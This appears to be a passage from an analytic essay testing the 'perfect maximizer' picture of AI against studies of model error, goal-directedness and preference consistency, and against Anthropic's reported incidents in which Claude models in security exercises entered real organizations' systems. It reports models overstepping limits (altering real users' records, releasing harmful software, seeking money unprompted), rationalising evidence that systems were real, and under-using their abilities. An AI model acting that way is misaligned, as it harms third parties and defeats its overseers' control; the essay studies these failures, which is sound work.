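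The steady and erratic machines have the same total error, but with opposite proportions of bias and variance. The last two rows show why error-incoherence is easy to misread. The new model has less bias and less variance than the old one, and a tenth of its total error, but its error-incoherence is higher because bias fell proportionally more than variance.

Hägele and colleagues applied related measures to Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's reasoning models and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the models usually attempted each at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But among attempts at the same question, the longer half still had more scattered errors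 than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate.

On easy questions, scattered error made up a smaller share of total error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (scattered error), meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

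Averaging several answers reduces error, because the average of *n* independent attempts has 1/*n* of the variance of a single attempt. If the new model in the table filled each bottle with the average of four attempts, its variance would fall from 16 to 4 and its error from 20 to 8. But an AI acting in the world often can't average several attempts, for example when it sends an email.

Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This challenges the usual picture of a misaligned AI, but it depends on treating inconsistent results as a sign of inconsistent aims. An agent with one fixed aim can still show high variance, as when a beginner at chess loses in a different way every game while always trying to win. Bias doesn't require an aim either, since a calculator with a faulty key gives the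 same wrong answer every time.

The same caution applies to *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), in which Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked six models to estimate how much a person would value various flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, which is a problem for anyone who relies on an AI to make such choices for them. But the models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the inconsistency could come from poor estimation and is weak evidence of what the models themselves would pursue.

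To find out whether an AI's aims are inconsistent, researchers would need to know what it was trying to do in each failed attempt, but Hägele and colleagues measured only the distance from the correct answer. They also chose tasks for which they believed training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error will come to dominate as models improve. Christiano's argument about AIs that game their grading concerns training that rewards the wrong thing, so these results don't count against it.

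Scattered errors do matter for premise 4, the claim that the more capable agent prevails. A campaign against humanity would take a long series of actions, and an AI might fail because its errors accumulated, even if its aim never changed.

### Effort towards a given goal

A model can fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

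(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

In one test of goal-directedness, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks, but each measurement is slightly wrong, so it should measure each block several times. Suppose random choices would give an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model would reach 17 if it measured as carefully as it could. If it actually reaches 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres available, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model with poor measuring skills could still score 1 by making full use of them.

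Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the steps of a task separately. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and found that most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block again, but didn't, and built a worse tower. Urging the models to try harder helped, but didn't close the gap between their abilities and their performance.

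The models ranked fairly similarly from task to task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a stable trait of a model rather than an effect of one task. But these models are old by late 2026 standards, and every task involved blocks. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how far a model pursued the goal in its instructions. A model that skimped on measurements might have had no other goal, or it might have learned in training to keep its answers short.

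*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent on tasks in altered environments, then checked whether information about the goal could be read from the agent's internal activity. The agent kept to its goal when the environment changed without becoming harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But it was sensitive to irrelevant objects that looked like goals, which a perfect maximizer would ignore. It also did worse on harder tasks, though this is weaker evidence against goal-directedness because the agent may have lacked the ability.

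### Four incidents in security tests

Little was at stake in the experiments so far. In a common type of security exercise, an AI has to break into a fictional organization's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations during such exercises. The company found a fourth case in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

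The instructions in all four cases said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. As is usual in these tests, the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. In September Anthropic published an assessment of how the models had behaved:

- Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software to the public and entered a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, and downloaded and changed users' records.
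- An internal research model decided that the internet it could see was a replica. It entered an outside organization's system, and stopped when it recognized a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up after accidentally making its task impossible. The command for giving up didn't work, and it eventually entered an outside system. It tried to give up seven more times along the way.

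The assessment leaves out a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The testers in that case had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now says it trusted those statements too much. Its September assessment identifies two problems, recklessness (a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task) and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the model to continue).

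The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the information the original had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized evidence of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with changes. At one point, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from continuing by the same route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the replays.

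Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch worked well if the reminder was recent:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| **Immediately before the model's next action** | 90% |
| **One turn earlier** | 55% |
| **Two turns earlier** | 45% |
| **Three turns earlier** | 40% |
| **No reminder** | 0% |

In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between AIs, and no goal beyond the assigned task. But when Anthropic asked Mythos 5 during replays whether it might be causing harm, the model admitted the possibility in 27% of the answers it was told would stay private and 13% of the others. Tools for reading its internal activity also gave weak signs that it sometimes had doubts it didn't write down.

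Anthropic was assessing its own products and relied heavily on AI graders to sort the models' answers. METR, an organization that tests AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. The four cases also involved only seven runs, too few to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. But another AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The newer models also acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

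### A maximizer or a bad judge

The incidents fit the optimizer model in some important ways. The models kept working towards the hidden information throughout each run, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. When it needed a phone number for one step, it looked for money to buy one, although nobody had told it to acquire money. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The long runs also show that a model can make scattered errors and still pursue one goal for many hours.

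Other features fit poor judgment better. Opus 4.7 could not have found the hidden information in the real company's records, because the exercise's designers had never put it there. A good maximizer would have tried to find that out before wasting effort on the wrong target. Yet in replays, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

Biased reasoning also departs from expected-utility theory, which keeps the probability of an outcome separate from its utility. A maximizer that cared only about its task might attack a system it believed was real, but it would have no reason to persuade itself that the system was fake. The models' errors here look more human than alien, because people often reason this way, as the American analysts did when they explained away the missing Soviet missiles.

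The effect of reminders is hard to explain with a fixed utility function. The reminder contained the same instruction whether it came right before an action or three turns earlier, so an agent with fixed aims should have given it equal weight either way. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent activity overrides what it has been told. The behavior looks more like that of an agent whose utility function changes with context, or of a person too absorbed in a job to remember why they are doing it.

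Authority affected the models too. In replays, Opus 4.7 kept interacting with the real company's system about 69% of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%), but a notice that access was forbidden reduced it to 23%, and a stronger note from the person running the exercise reduced it to zero. Bostrom's paperclip machine would have kept trying while it had any chance of success, but the internal research model always abandoned its task within four turns of losing its target if the instructions said it could stop without penalty.

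The research model's decision to stop attacking a real company is less reassuring. When Anthropic replayed the ten actions after the model had recognized the name, the model backed off in only 5.5% of cases. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, there would be about a 32% chance that it was still continuing after 200 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances were close to independent, and if they were not, the model might have gone on much longer.

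Poor judgment is still dangerous. The owners of the real systems suffered the same intrusion whether the AI was a ruthless optimizer or had misunderstood its situation. But the remedies differ, because better evidence and clearer limits can correct a mistake about what is real or permitted, while an AI with a fixed hostile aim would treat them as obstacles.

Anthropic reports that it trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks where the right response was to accept failure. It released the other version because employees found it more usable and the company expected customers to agree. It now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of them scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The difference supports the critics who say that an AI's behaviour depends heavily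 on how developers train it. But the release decision supports the pessimists' prediction that commercial pressure will favour agents with fewer restraints.

### What this means for the idealization defence

In forced-choice experiments, more capable models usually have fewer cyclic preferences and stronger preferences overall, which on one measure supports the claim that AIs approach the perfect maximizer as they improve. But Zhou and Ackerman found that although their models' choices fitted a utility function well, the models made no extra effort for the outcomes they ranked highest. Anyone who treats consistent choices as a step towards the ideal therefore needs separate evidence that those choices guide behaviour.

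*The Hot Mess of AI* is harder to interpret. If imperfections matter less as models improve, the perfect maximizer becomes a better guide to their behavior. That seems to happen on easy questions. On the hardest ones, inconsistency between attempts can make up a growing share of the error, which suggests that the imperfections still matter. Total error still fell as the models grew, so a defender of the optimizer model can fairly say that they were getting closer to the right answer even on the hardest questions. But this doesn't show that their aims were becoming more stable.

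The block-building experiments show that the models of early 2025 were poor approximations of an agent that does everything it can for its goal. This is unlikely to last. Everitt and colleagues warn that developers could use their measure to train more goal-directed models, and customers would presumably welcome an AI that put full effort into its work. The idealized optimizer could then become a more accurate description of AI because companies chose to build such systems, even if intelligence does not lead to maximization as a general law.

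The incidents weaken the defence and strengthen the warning. Models that discounted evidence, forgot instructions and sometimes tried to quit were dangerous anyway, so the warning doesn't depend on AI being a perfect maximizer. Anthropic's newer models behaved better in the simulated exercise. Mythos 5.1, the most capable Claude model in the comparison, took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5. If more capable models kept behaving better, that would be hard to explain with the optimizer model. But Anthropic had also changed its training, so this comparison can't separate the effects of capability and training.

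No model in these studies could have taken over the world, so premise 4 remains untested. The studies also didn't track any aim from one task to the next. In the experiments on effort and in the security tests, the aim came from a person's instructions, and the longest run lasted about 34 hours. The premises about aims concern an AI with an aim of its own that lasts beyond the task. To test them, researchers would need to look for the same unprompted aim across many unrelated tasks and see whether the AI gave anything up to pursue it.
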